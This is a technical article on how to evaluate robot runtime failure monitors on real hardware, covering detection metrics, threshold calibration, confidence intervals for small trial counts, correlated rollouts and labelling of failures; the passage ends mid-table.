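# Evaluating robot runtime monitors on real hardware rather than simulation

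## What a robot runtime monitor is and how it is scored

A robot runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a robot's controller, scores the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, and raises an alarm when the score suggests that the task is going wrong. The controllers discussed here are neural networks trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and the robot's own state into movements. Roboticists call such a controller a policy, and a large policy that also takes a written instruction a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which a learned policy works, so it can fail in ways its builders did not foresee. Most of the evidence that monitors catch these failures comes from simulators, where it is easy to run thousands of attempts. How much of that measured reliability remains on a physical robot is a separate question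 that depends heavily on what the evaluators measured.

### The parts of a monitor

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a two-armed robot that folds a red towel. The robot's policy uses the latest camera images and joint positions to plan a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, and the policy then plans again from new images. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout.

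Some rollouts in this experiment were deliberately made harder. In one setting, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. In another, the towel started crumpled, next to a blue spatula absent from the training data. Conditions unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and familiar ones are called in-distribution (ID). The robot sometimes folded the crumpled towel anyway. Such a rollout is an example of harmless novelty, which means that the policy succeeds under an OOD condition.

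The monitor computes a score at every planning step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In one rollout the alarm came as the second fold failed, and in another as the left arm failed to complete the first fold. The remaining part is the response to the alarm, for which *SAFE* (2025), a study of monitors for VLAs, lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues found in their 2024 survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that most research goes no further than the alarm. The default responses carry risks. A human driver may need more time to take over than the situation allows, and emergency braking on a motorway can cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

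Monitors differ mostly in where the score comes from. Xu and colleagues' best score measures how far the current images and robot state are from those in successful demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares successive plans, which overlap in time because the robot executes only the start of each one. Large differences between plans for the same future moment suggest erratic behaviour. Agia also sends video of the rollout, with a task description and the time elapsed, to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text), which returns "ok" or "failure". *SAFE* trains a small classifier on the VLA's internal features, using both successful and failed rollouts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second copy of the policy and measures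 how much the two copies disagree.

No single source covers every kind of failure. A robot that smoothly puts an object in the wrong place produces consistent plans. On simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, Agia found that plan disagreement caught only 44% of the failures, and that adding the vision-language model raised the figure to 93%.

### Counting alarms

Evaluators usually judge a monitor one rollout at a time. Under the rule Agia uses, an alarm at any step of a failed rollout is a true positive, and a failed rollout with no alarm is a false negative, or miss. An alarm at any step of a successful rollout is a false positive, or false alarm, and a successful rollout with no alarm is a true negative. To apply this rule, someone must first decide which rollouts failed, which is harder than it sounds.

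Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the four counts, the standard measures are:

- detection rate (also called recall) = TP / (TP + FN)
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- balanced accuracy = the average of the detection rate and TN / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that were right
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical test of 50 towel-folding rollouts, 20 fail. The monitor raises an alarm on 16 of the 20 failures and 3 of the 30 successes. The middle column of the table gives the results. In the outer columns, the monitor is the same and only the number of failures changes.

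| | 10 of 50 fail | 20 of 50 fail | 40 of 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| False negatives | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| False positives | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| True negatives | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 67% | 84% | 97% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Precision rises from 67% to 97%, and F1 rises too, although the monitor has not improved. This matters for physical tests because the experimenters largely choose the share of failures by staging the conditions. Agia's physical test, in which a robot pushes a chair under a table, used ten failed and ten successful rollouts. A robot in routine use should fail far less often. If the invented monitor ran on 1,000 rollouts with 20 failures, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of 14%. The detection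 rate and false alarm rate carry over better to routine use, but only if the failures and successes there resemble those in the test.

Balanced accuracy has a different weakness: it treats missed failures and false alarms as equally bad. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50%, and so does one that always raises an alarm. A score of 85% could mean that the monitor catches every failure but interrupts 30% of good rollouts, or that it misses 30% of failures but never interrupts a good rollout. That difference matters to someone running a robot near people.

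Unlike these measures, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is also unaffected by the share of failures, but it does not show whether anyone can find a good threshold before seeing the test results. The area under the precision-recall curve also covers all thresholds, but it averages precision across detection rates, so it depends on the share of positives. Random guessing gives a value equal to that share.

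Detection time measures how early a monitor raises its alarm. Römer and colleagues average the time of the first alarm over the failures the monitor caught and express it as a fraction of the task's longest rollout. A monitor can have a short detection time and still raise many false alarms. In Agia's simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar size, a monitor that measured distance from familiar observations raised its alarms after 1.59 seconds on average, compared with 14.72 seconds for plan disagreement. But the faster monitor also raised an alarm on every successful rollout, while plan disagreement raised none on 93% of them. Römer and colleagues therefore rank detection times only among monitors that catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successes.

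### Ranking steps is not judging rollouts

The same metrics can also be calculated over individual time steps, where the numbers mean something else. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, on five simulated manipulation tasks. The policy completed 57 of 100 rollouts with normal images and 17 with a black rectangle over part of the image. They recorded one layer's activations at every step and fitted a probe (here a logistic regression) to separate the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones. Within the failed rollouts with the black rectangle, the best probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.972 but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.352.

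Both numbers can be true because the steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose a rollout has 500 steps and 16 of them fall in the warning window. A threshold that flags 5% of the other 484 steps produces about 24 wrong flags and at most 16 right ones, so precision cannot exceed 40%. The probe was still far better than guessing. A much weaker monitor in the same comparison had a ROC-AUC of 0.585 and a precision-recall area of 0.035.

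The test contained only failed rollouts, so neither figure shows how well the probe tells failing rollouts from successful ones, or how often it would raise a false alarm on a successful one. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on rollouts with the same tasks, starting states and random seed, and they say this shows separability in hindsight, not prediction on independent rollouts. The failure times came from automatic rules that nobody had checked by hand. When no rule fired, the logger recorded the failure at the time limit, so on those rollouts a probe that only tracked elapsed time would appear to give early warning. When Mahato and Ren replaced the black rectangle with camera jitter without refitting the probe, ROC-AUC fell to 0.689.

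They also tried the probe as an alarm, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on rollouts with normal images. Warnings were active on only 2.63% of steps but began 3.32 times per rollout on average. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA fails 43 of 100 such rollouts even without a monitor. Still, Agia's counting rule treats a successful rollout as a false positive if it contains even one warning. They also set the threshold using the same rollouts on which they counted the warnings.

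Scoring by rollout or by step can change which monitor ranks higher. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) scored several detectors both ways on π0, another VLA, using simulated tasks that the detectors had not been trained on. ActProbe, which uses the size and consistency of the planned movements, had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than one version of the *SAFE* classifier for rollouts (0.695 versus 0.677). For steps, ActProbe's ROC-AUC was 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the *SAFE* classifier's was 0.766.

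### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration is the usual way to choose a threshold without looking at the test data. The evaluator runs the policy until it has completed, say, 19 successful rollouts that were not used to train the monitor. For each rollout in this calibration set, the evaluator records the highest score at any step, then sets the threshold at the largest of the 19 values. If another successful rollout is the same sort as these, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of ranking first and raising a false alarm. With 99 calibration rollouts, setting the threshold at the fifth-largest value gives the same 5% chance, and the threshold no longer depends on a single extreme rollout.

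This works because it uses the highest score from each whole rollout. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent steps, it would interrupt 63% of successful rollouts. Real steps are not independent, but more steps still mean more chances for a false alarm.

Römer and colleagues use this simple version, with one constant threshold per task. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* let the threshold vary over the rollout, because a score may normally be higher while the robot grasps the towel than while it approaches. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful rollouts at that moment plus a margin. Both versions guarantee that a new successful rollout stays below the threshold for its whole length with at least the chosen probability.

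The guarantee requires calibration rollouts and later successful rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would change none of the probabilities. Independent rollouts under fixed conditions meet this requirement, but a new lamp, a different towel or a retrained policy can violate it. So can calibration data that seems suitable. When Agia calibrated on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, instead of on the policy's own rollouts, false alarms rose significantly. On Xu and colleagues' physical robot, some monitors with thresholds set under familiar conditions flagged nearly every rollout that began in an unfamiliar one, including successful ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) tests one possible remedy, which is to include deliberately perturbed cases when training and calibrating the detector.

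Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A score that was random noise would pass calibration and raise an alarm on 5% of successful rollouts and about 5% of failed ones. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails, so a 5% false alarm rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct. A guarantee on detection would need failed rollouts for calibration, as Agia points out, and these are harder to collect safely.

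### What changes on a physical robot

Several things that a simulator holds fixed will vary on hardware. Cameras develop faults such as noise and shifted pixels, and light and weather change. Ferreira and colleagues class both as shifts that alter the input but not the objects in the scene. Friction between the gripper and the cloth changes as the finger pads wear. A mobile robot's motors may respond differently as the battery drains. Experimenters can add any of these changes to a simulator, but only if they think to include them.

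Latency is easy to overlook in simulation because a simulator, unlike a physical scene, can pause while the monitor computes. Xu and colleagues tested a plan-disagreement monitor that sampled 256 plans per step and took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 seconds for their own score. They left the slower monitor out of their hardware experiments for that reason, although it had been among the three best in 9 of 16 simulated accuracy comparisons. Smaller delays also require a trade-off between accuracy and speed. The policy that Römer and colleagues ran on their robot needs 170 milliseconds to produce a plan. Using more copies of the policy raised the monitor's balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points but added 162 milliseconds. In replay, evaluators run the monitor afterwards on a recorded rollout, so they miss the delay unless they measure it separately.

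After each physical run, someone has to put the towel back by hand, and they never reproduce exactly the same start. A simulator restores a stored starting state exactly, which is how Mahato and Ren came to fit and test their probe on matching rollouts. Resetting by hand makes such accidental reuse less likely, but it also means that two monitors tested in separate physical runs face slightly different tests.

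Each of those resets takes human time, so hardware tests use far fewer rollouts than simulated ones. Xu and colleagues used 50 rollouts for the hardware tasks and 2,000 for the simulated ones, and gave the human time required as the reason. Römer and colleagues had 152 physical test rollouts and 1,800 in their largest simulated test. Agia's chair-pushing test used 20 rollouts and a threshold calibrated on ten more, so one missed failure would change the detection rate by ten percentage points.

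## What a few dozen physical trials can establish

Most studies of robot policies report success rates based on about 20 to 40 physical trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A monitor's detection rate is estimated from even fewer, because only the failed trials count towards it.

### How precise is a detection rate?

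Suppose a monitor catches 7 of 8 failures, an observed rate of 87.5%. A monitor that catches only 60% of failures in the long run would do at least this well in 11% of such tests, so the result hardly rules out 60%. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, collects all the long-run rates that a result leaves open. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of catching exactly i of n failures is

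P(i) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. When a monitor has caught k failures, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which catching k or more has a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the value at which catching k or fewer has a 2.5% chance. For 7 of 8, the lower end solves 8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025, which gives 47%. The upper end solves 1 − p⁸ = 0.025, which gives 99.7%.

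*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this interval to certify policies' failure rates because the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size or true rate. The rollouts must be independent and drawn from the same conditions.

A common shortcut calculates the interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. With ten trials, this gives about ±30 percentage points near a rate of 50% and ±19 near 90%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports these figures and advises at least 100 trials per task for any claim about a single task. The shortcut is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1, where the rates of monitors that work well fall. For 9 of 10, it gives an interval from 71% to 109%, while the exact interval runs from 55% to 99.7%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends exact intervals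 or the similar Wilson intervals for such rates.

| Failures caught | Observed detection rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 47% to 99.7% |
| 15 of 18 | 83% | 59% to 96% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

The table omits the number of successful rollouts because it does not affect these intervals. Successes help estimate a monitor's false alarm rate but not its detection rate, so detection is harder to test when a policy rarely fails. For example, the towel-folding policy that Xu and colleagues ran under familiar conditions failed only twice in 50 rollouts. A monitor that caught both failures would have a perfect detection score, but its interval would start at 16%.

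Balanced accuracy inherits the problem. Its standard error, the typical distance between a measured value and the true one, is approximately

½ × √( D(1 − D)/n_F + A(1 − A)/n_S )

for detection rate D, false alarm rate A, n_F failures and n_S successes. In the hypothetical towel-folding test with 20 failures and 30 successes (D = 80%, A = 10%), the balanced accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 75% to 95%. The 20 failures account for nearly three quarters of the variance.

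These widths matter when comparing physical results with simulated ones. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 11 of 12 failures (92%) in a simulated toolbox-sorting task and 15 of 18 (83%) when a physical robot packed reels. These results are consistent with either no drop in the detection rate on hardware or a large one. The monitor missed four of the 30 failures, and if it were equally good in both settings, at least three of those misses would occur in the physical test 47% of the time. The tasks also differed, so even a clear gap would not have isolated the effect of hardware.

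### When nothing goes wrong

A test with no misses still leaves room for some. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is a one-sided 95% confidence bound, which is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

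If a monitor catches all of 10 failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence (the 3/n approximation gives 30% because it is rough for small n). If it catches all of 30, the miss rate could still be about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 failures with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. If the policy fails in 30% of rollouts, collecting 300 failures takes about 1,000 rollouts, or 50 hours at three minutes each including the reset. If it fails in 5%, collecting them takes about 6,000 rollouts.

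The same rule applies to false alarms, with successes in place of failures. *RoboMonitor* triggered no false recoveries in 40 physical trials. The robot completed 35 of them, 13 after recovering from real failures, so nothing had gone wrong in the other 22. Zero false alarms in 22 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. At that rate, a factory robot that repeated the task 500 times a day could stop for no reason about 60 times a day.

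### ROC-AUC has an error bar too

With 30 failures and 30 successes, ROC-AUC rests on 900 comparisons. They are far from 900 independent pieces of evidence, because each rollout takes part in 30 of them. One oddly high-scoring success lowers the result 30 times over. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a standard approximation, allows for this. For a ROC-AUC of A it gives

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n_F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_S − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n_F × n_S)

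with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random failures both score above one random success, and Q₂ the chance that one random failure scores above two random successes. The expressions for both assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but the result is usually close enough for planning a test.

The best *SAFE* classifier reached an A of about 0.64 on physical tasks absent from its training data. For A = 0.64, Q₁ = 0.471, Q₂ = 0.500 and A² = 0.410. With 30 failures and 30 successes, the standard error is √(4.61/900) = 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.78, so such a test can barely distinguish the monitor from guessing. With 90 of each, as in each *SAFE* test on new tasks, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the interval narrows to 0.56 to 0.72. A simulated test with 1,000 of each would have a standard error of 0.012.

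The standard error also depends on the split between failures and successes. At this ROC-AUC, a hundred rollouts give a standard error of 0.055 with 50 failures and 50 successes, but 0.10 with 10 failures and 90 successes. This is a good reason to stage difficult conditions, which cause more failures.

### Calibrating a threshold on 13 rollouts

Conformal calibration's guarantee holds for small samples but weakens as the sample shrinks. With n calibration rollouts, the ranking argument gives a 1/(n + 1) chance of a false alarm, so a 5% guarantee needs at least 19 rollouts. With fewer, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold. An evaluator who insisted on 5% would have to set the threshold at infinity, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

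Xu and colleagues had 13 successful rollouts for setting the width of their threshold band on the crumpled towel. They chose a false alarm rate of 5%, but with 13 rollouts the expected rate could be no lower than 1/14, or about 7%. Varying the chosen rate between 1% and 10% hardly changed the hardware results, which they attributed to the small number of rollouts. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because with 13 scores any chosen rate below 7% requires a threshold above the highest score.

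Even the 7% is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have collected, and the one actually collected may happen to lack high-scoring rollouts. The monitor's actual false alarm rate exceeds x only if none of the calibration rollouts came from the highest-scoring fraction x of all the successful rollouts the policy could produce. This has probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which for n = 13 falls to 5% at x = 0.21. So even if every assumption of the method holds, there is a 5% chance that the finished monitor will interrupt more than 21% of good rollouts.

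The next table extends the calculation. In the last two rows the threshold is a lower-ranked score, chosen to keep the average at 5%.

| Successful calibration rollouts | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Rate exceeded with a one-in-twenty chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest score | 9.1% | 26% |
| 13 | highest score | 7.1% | 21% |
| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 15% |
| 99 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 9% |
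| 600 | 30th highest | 5.0% | 6.5% |

In simulation, Xu and colleagues set the band width with 523 to 693 successful rollouts of the same type of policy. The nominal false alarm rate was 5% both in simulation and on the robot. The finished monitor's actual rate would be fairly close to 5% in simulation, but it could be several times higher on the robot. A monitor could therefore raise more false alarms on hardware even if its scores behaved exactly as they did in the simulator.

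A few trials of the finished threshold on the robot would not establish its false alarm rate precisely. If a test contains 12 successes and the monitor interrupts none of them, the actual false alarm rate could still be 22%.

### Errors that the usual error bars leave out

Many papers give a spread with each result, but it often measures something other than the uncertainty from running only a few trials. *SAFE* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.642 ± 0.059 for its best classifier on new physical tasks. The best competing detector, which measures distances between the policy's internal features and stored examples, scored 0.603 ± 0.048. The ± is a standard deviation over five runs. Each run used a different choice of three held-out tasks from the thirteen and a new random seed, which affects things like a network's starting weights.

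Varying only the seed shows how much the score would change if someone retrained the detector on the same recordings, but not how much it would change if the robot performed the tasks again. A detector with no random element would have a seed spread of zero, even if its test set contained only two failures. Changing the held-out tasks, as *SAFE* does, captures some of the missing variation because the test rollouts change. But all five runs drew on the same 780 recordings, and tasks could recur across runs, so they are not five independent experiments.

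The gap of 0.039 between the two detectors is about the same size as the standard error for one run, which is about 0.04 for each detector. Averaging five runs reduces that error by an amount that depends on how much the runs overlap. Testing both detectors on the same rollouts also makes the comparison more reliable, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The most useful figure would be how often one detector beat the other on the same split, but the published averages and spreads do not show this. Without that figure, the physical result favours the *SAFE* classifier only weakly.

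#### Rollouts that resemble each other

All the formulas so far treat rollouts as independent. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a guide to good practice in testing policies. They ran each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements of the shirt. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of rollouts. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Repeating an arrangement added little information because the first result largely predicted the other four.

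A standard correction expresses this as an effective sample size. If n rollouts come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent rollouts. With 25 rollouts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 8. Large groups do damage even at low correlations. Ninety failures from three tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1, are worth about 23 independent failures for estimating a detection rate on new tasks. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding repeats, which makes the six physical tasks in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a study of another VLA monitor, valuable beyond their rollout count. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, applies the same reasoning to claims about unfamiliar objects: the number that matters is how many objects the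 robot tried, not how many rollouts it made.

A monitor's results may also be correlated because a policy tends to keep failing in the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray, with 13 and 14 successes in 20 trials. The first policy dropped the bar or failed to grasp it in six of its seven failures. The second grasped the bar every time, and all six of its failures came afterwards. A monitor that looked for bad grasps might catch nearly all of the first policy's failures and none of the second's. An evaluator who tested the monitor on only one of these policies would see consistent results and a misleadingly narrow interval.

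Differences between sessions can be larger than any of this. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting arrangements, but in 0 of 8 from the same arrangements after a reorganisation of the lab. The exact interval for the first session, 41% to 85%, does not account for a change in the room. A monitor calibrated before the reorganisation would have been used afterwards with a different policy success rate and probably different images.

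#### Choosing the winner

Picking the best of many monitors on a small test set inflates its score. If ten monitors each catch 80% of failures in the long run and are tested on eight failures, each has a 17% chance of catching all eight. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 84%. The evaluator would then probably report a perfect detection rate for a monitor whose long-run rate is 80%.

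*SAFE* compared thirteen detectors on its physical recordings. If all thirteen had a true ROC-AUC of 0.60 and independent errors, the highest score in a single test with 90 successful and 90 failed rollouts would average 0.67. Testing the detectors on the same recordings makes their errors partly shared, which reduces this inflation. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest score would still average about 0.65.

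Luck need not explain the *SAFE* result. *SAFE* proposed the classifier in advance, tuned the settings of all the detectors on tasks other than the held-out ones, and found the same classifier ahead on familiar physical tasks, by 0.868 to 0.804. The inflation is a greater danger for a reader who takes the top row of a results table as the performance to expect. Choosing the monitor on one set of rollouts and reporting its score on another avoids this problem, but that is difficult with only 20 rollouts.

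### Getting more from each physical rollout

Much of the published good practice takes little robot time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down detailed success criteria beforehand and having someone other than the person who wrote them judge the runs. Evaluators should match starting conditions by marking the table or overlaying a reference image on the camera view. They should alternate between the policies within one session, without knowing which one is running. They should also report the number of trials as well as the success percentage, because it affects how certain a comparison can be. For two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 rollouts, Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated an 11% probability that the second was actually better. With ten times as many rollouts and almost the same percentages, there was hardly any doubt that the first was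 better.

Large evaluations do not always follow such advice. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, RoboArena, a project in which seven institutions compare policies over thousands of rollouts, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

#### Paired tests

Several monitors can process the same recording, so a paired comparison of monitors can be exact, whereas two policies can only be started from conditions as similar as a person can make them. Comparing two monitors then requires only the rollouts on which they disagree.

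If monitor A catches 17 of 20 failures and monitor B catches 11 of a separate 20, a standard exact test gives an 8% chance of a difference at least this large between equally good monitors. Testing both monitors on the same 20 failures can give stronger evidence from the same counts, without another rollout. Suppose A caught everything that B caught, plus six more. If the monitors were equally good, each failure caught by only one of them would be equally likely to be caught by either, so the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁶, or 3%. The gain depends on the monitors mostly agreeing. If A caught nine failures that B missed and B caught three that A missed, the chance would be 15%.

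Replaying shared recordings is already a common way to evaluate monitors, and *SAFE* used it for all its detectors. This method assumes that an alarm would not have changed the rollout. Once an alarm stops the robot, the two monitors produce different rollouts that cannot be paired exactly.

#### Stopping when the answer is clear

Fixing the number of trials in advance may waste robot time if the difference is obvious, or leave too few trials to settle a subtle one. Adding trials and repeating an ordinary test each time makes false findings more likely. With ten equally spaced tests, each at a nominal 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false finding rises to about 19%.

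Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present a sequential test called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Before the first trial, the evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of declaring a difference that is not there. An optimisation program then computes, for each possible pair of success counts after each trial, whether to stop and name a winner or continue. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the planned trials, so the evaluator can check the results after every trial without exceeding the chosen error rate.

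In one physical comparison, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 rollouts. STEP would have needed 19 to 23 rollouts per policy to reach a decision, depending on the maximum chosen. In another, one policy for wiping up a spill succeeded in 80% of rollouts with familiar objects and 28% with an unfamiliar towel and mug, and 8 to 13 rollouts per condition were enough. Monitor evaluators need a comparison like the second one to check whether a staged change really harms the policy.

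Small differences still take many trials to detect. A VLA put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 rollouts when distracting objects were rare and in 59 of 100 when they were more common, and the test was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if these were the true rates, a decision would require a budget of about 500 trials. The main saving they report, up to 32% fewer trials, is relative to earlier sequential tests.

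STEP assumes independent yes-or-no outcomes from fixed conditions. The towel rollouts repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so the conclusion applies more to those arrangements than to towels in general. Graded scores can further reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a sequential test on task progress used about 45% fewer hardware trials, and that establishing one difference took 80 trials with yes-or-no outcomes but 18 with a continuous score.

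Snyder and colleagues applied STEP only to policies. A version for comparing two monitors could treat each failed rollout as a trial, with "caught" or "missed" as the outcome. Evaluators cannot produce failures on demand, so a limit on failures would not fix the number of rollouts. STEP also treats the two series of outcomes as independent, which they are not when both monitors process the same recordings. In that case, the sequential test would have to use the failures that one monitor caught and the other missed.

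#### Correcting a simulator with physical rollouts

Badithela and colleagues combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones through prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for correcting cheap, biased predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. The evaluator draws a large set of setups at random, such as objects and starting positions, and simulates all of them. A random subset of n setups also goes to the physical robot. The estimate of real performance is

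average simulated score over all setups + average of (physical score − simulated score) over the n paired setups

Suppose the simulated success rate is 78% over 760 setups. On the 60 paired setups, the success rate is 80% in simulation and 62% on the robot. The correction is therefore −18 points, and the estimate is 60%. This is slightly below the robot's 62% because the 60 setups appear, from the simulations, to be a little easier than average. The correction removes the simulator's bias, but the estimate is still less precise if the gap between simulated and physical scores varies unpredictably. The method is more precise than physical trials alone only if the difference between paired scores varies less than the physical scores themselves. When simulated and physical scores vary equally, that requires a correlation above 0.5.

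The experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the evaluators tested it on the other objects. Its simulated and physical scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for an equally narrow interval by just over 25%. For a version of the VLA π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction just over 20%. Most of that benefit came from the first 500 additional simulations, after which the number of physical trials, 60, limited further improvement. When Badithela and colleagues removed the hardest of the VLA's four starting positions but kept the same robot, policy and simulator, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. Much of the simulator's usefulness had apparently come from showing that one position was hard.

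These experiments also measured policies rather than monitors. Extending the method to false alarms or missed failures would take more than replacing one score with another, because the formula estimates an average over all setups, whereas a detection rate is an average over failures only, and a setup that fails on the robot may succeed in the simulator. One could estimate the share of rollouts that fail with an alarm and divide it by the share that fail at all, with an interval that allows for error in both estimates. The simulator would also have to predict when the monitor raises an alarm. For a monitor that scores camera images, this may require simulated images to match real ones more closely than they must to predict whether the gripper will hold a toy tomato.

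## Deciding which runs failed, and when

Calculating a monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate requires knowing which rollouts failed. A simulator can determine this itself, because it stores the position of every object and can check a rule such as "the mug is near the coffee dispenser". *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, describes such checks of the final state as available only in simulation. On a physical robot, a person or another program has to judge whether the rollout failed. Human judgement is usually closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but it is expensive and sometimes inconsistent.

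### Success or failure

The simplest label marks each rollout as a success or a failure. Even a simulator can get this wrong, because its rule may test only part of the task. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator's labels with a human annotator's on 6,500 simulated rollouts of 65 household actions, and the two agreed on only 69%. The simulator passed 22% of the rollouts that the annotator considered failures and rejected 37% of those the annotator considered successes. In one rollout, it passed a mug that was near the dispenser but lying on its side. It passed another in which the robot was supposed to lower the heat under a kettle but turned it up, because the knob was still within the range that the rule counted as low.

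Other simulators do much better. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports 99.8% agreement between labels made from video and the built-in rules of two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, on a random tenth of its simulated reference videos. Evaluators therefore have to check the quality of simulated labels for each simulator and set of tasks.

On hardware, the person running the robot often decides whether a rollout failed. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of seven policies on low-cost arms, an on-site operator could mark a rollout as successful, failed or "suboptimal", which meant the robot reached the goal but finished poorly. Operators marked only 89 of 2,518 rollouts as suboptimal. If borderline rollouts must be labeled as either successes or failures, whether an alarm on a clumsy success counts as correct or false can depend on the operator.

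A person's decision to take over can also serve as a label, and some monitors are trained on such decisions. This label takes no extra work when someone is already supervising the robot, and it includes a time. But the takeover ends the policy's attempt, so it's unknown whether the policy would have recovered. Suppose an operator takes over in 12 of 50 rollouts, and the policy would have recovered in four of those. A monitor that correctly raised no alarm in those four would be scored as missing four failures. Wan and colleagues also describe systems that request help automatically. Labels from those systems are less independent of the monitor, since an operator it has just called may be more likely to see a problem, and failures without a call may go unnoticed.

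### When did the failure start?

Measuring whether an alarm was early requires a time of failure, or onset, which researchers define differently. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) uses the first error, meaning the earliest observable moment when the robot's action causes a deviation that matters to the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the first irreversible mistake or the moment when the robot's behaviour becomes clearly unrecoverable. Someone watching a video may notice the failure only later. In a recording shown in *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the gripper let go too soon at 13.7 seconds, but the resulting spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds.

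Consider an invented 30-second rollout in which a robot has to put a cup of beads on a shelf:

- At 8 seconds it grips the cup by the rim instead of the body. It could still put the cup down and try again.
- At 14 seconds it releases the cup with the base partly over the edge of the shelf.
- At 17 seconds the cup tips over and the beads spill.

| Time of alarm | Onset at first error (8 s) | Onset at point of no return (14 s) | Onset at visible failure (17 s) |
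|---|---|---|---|
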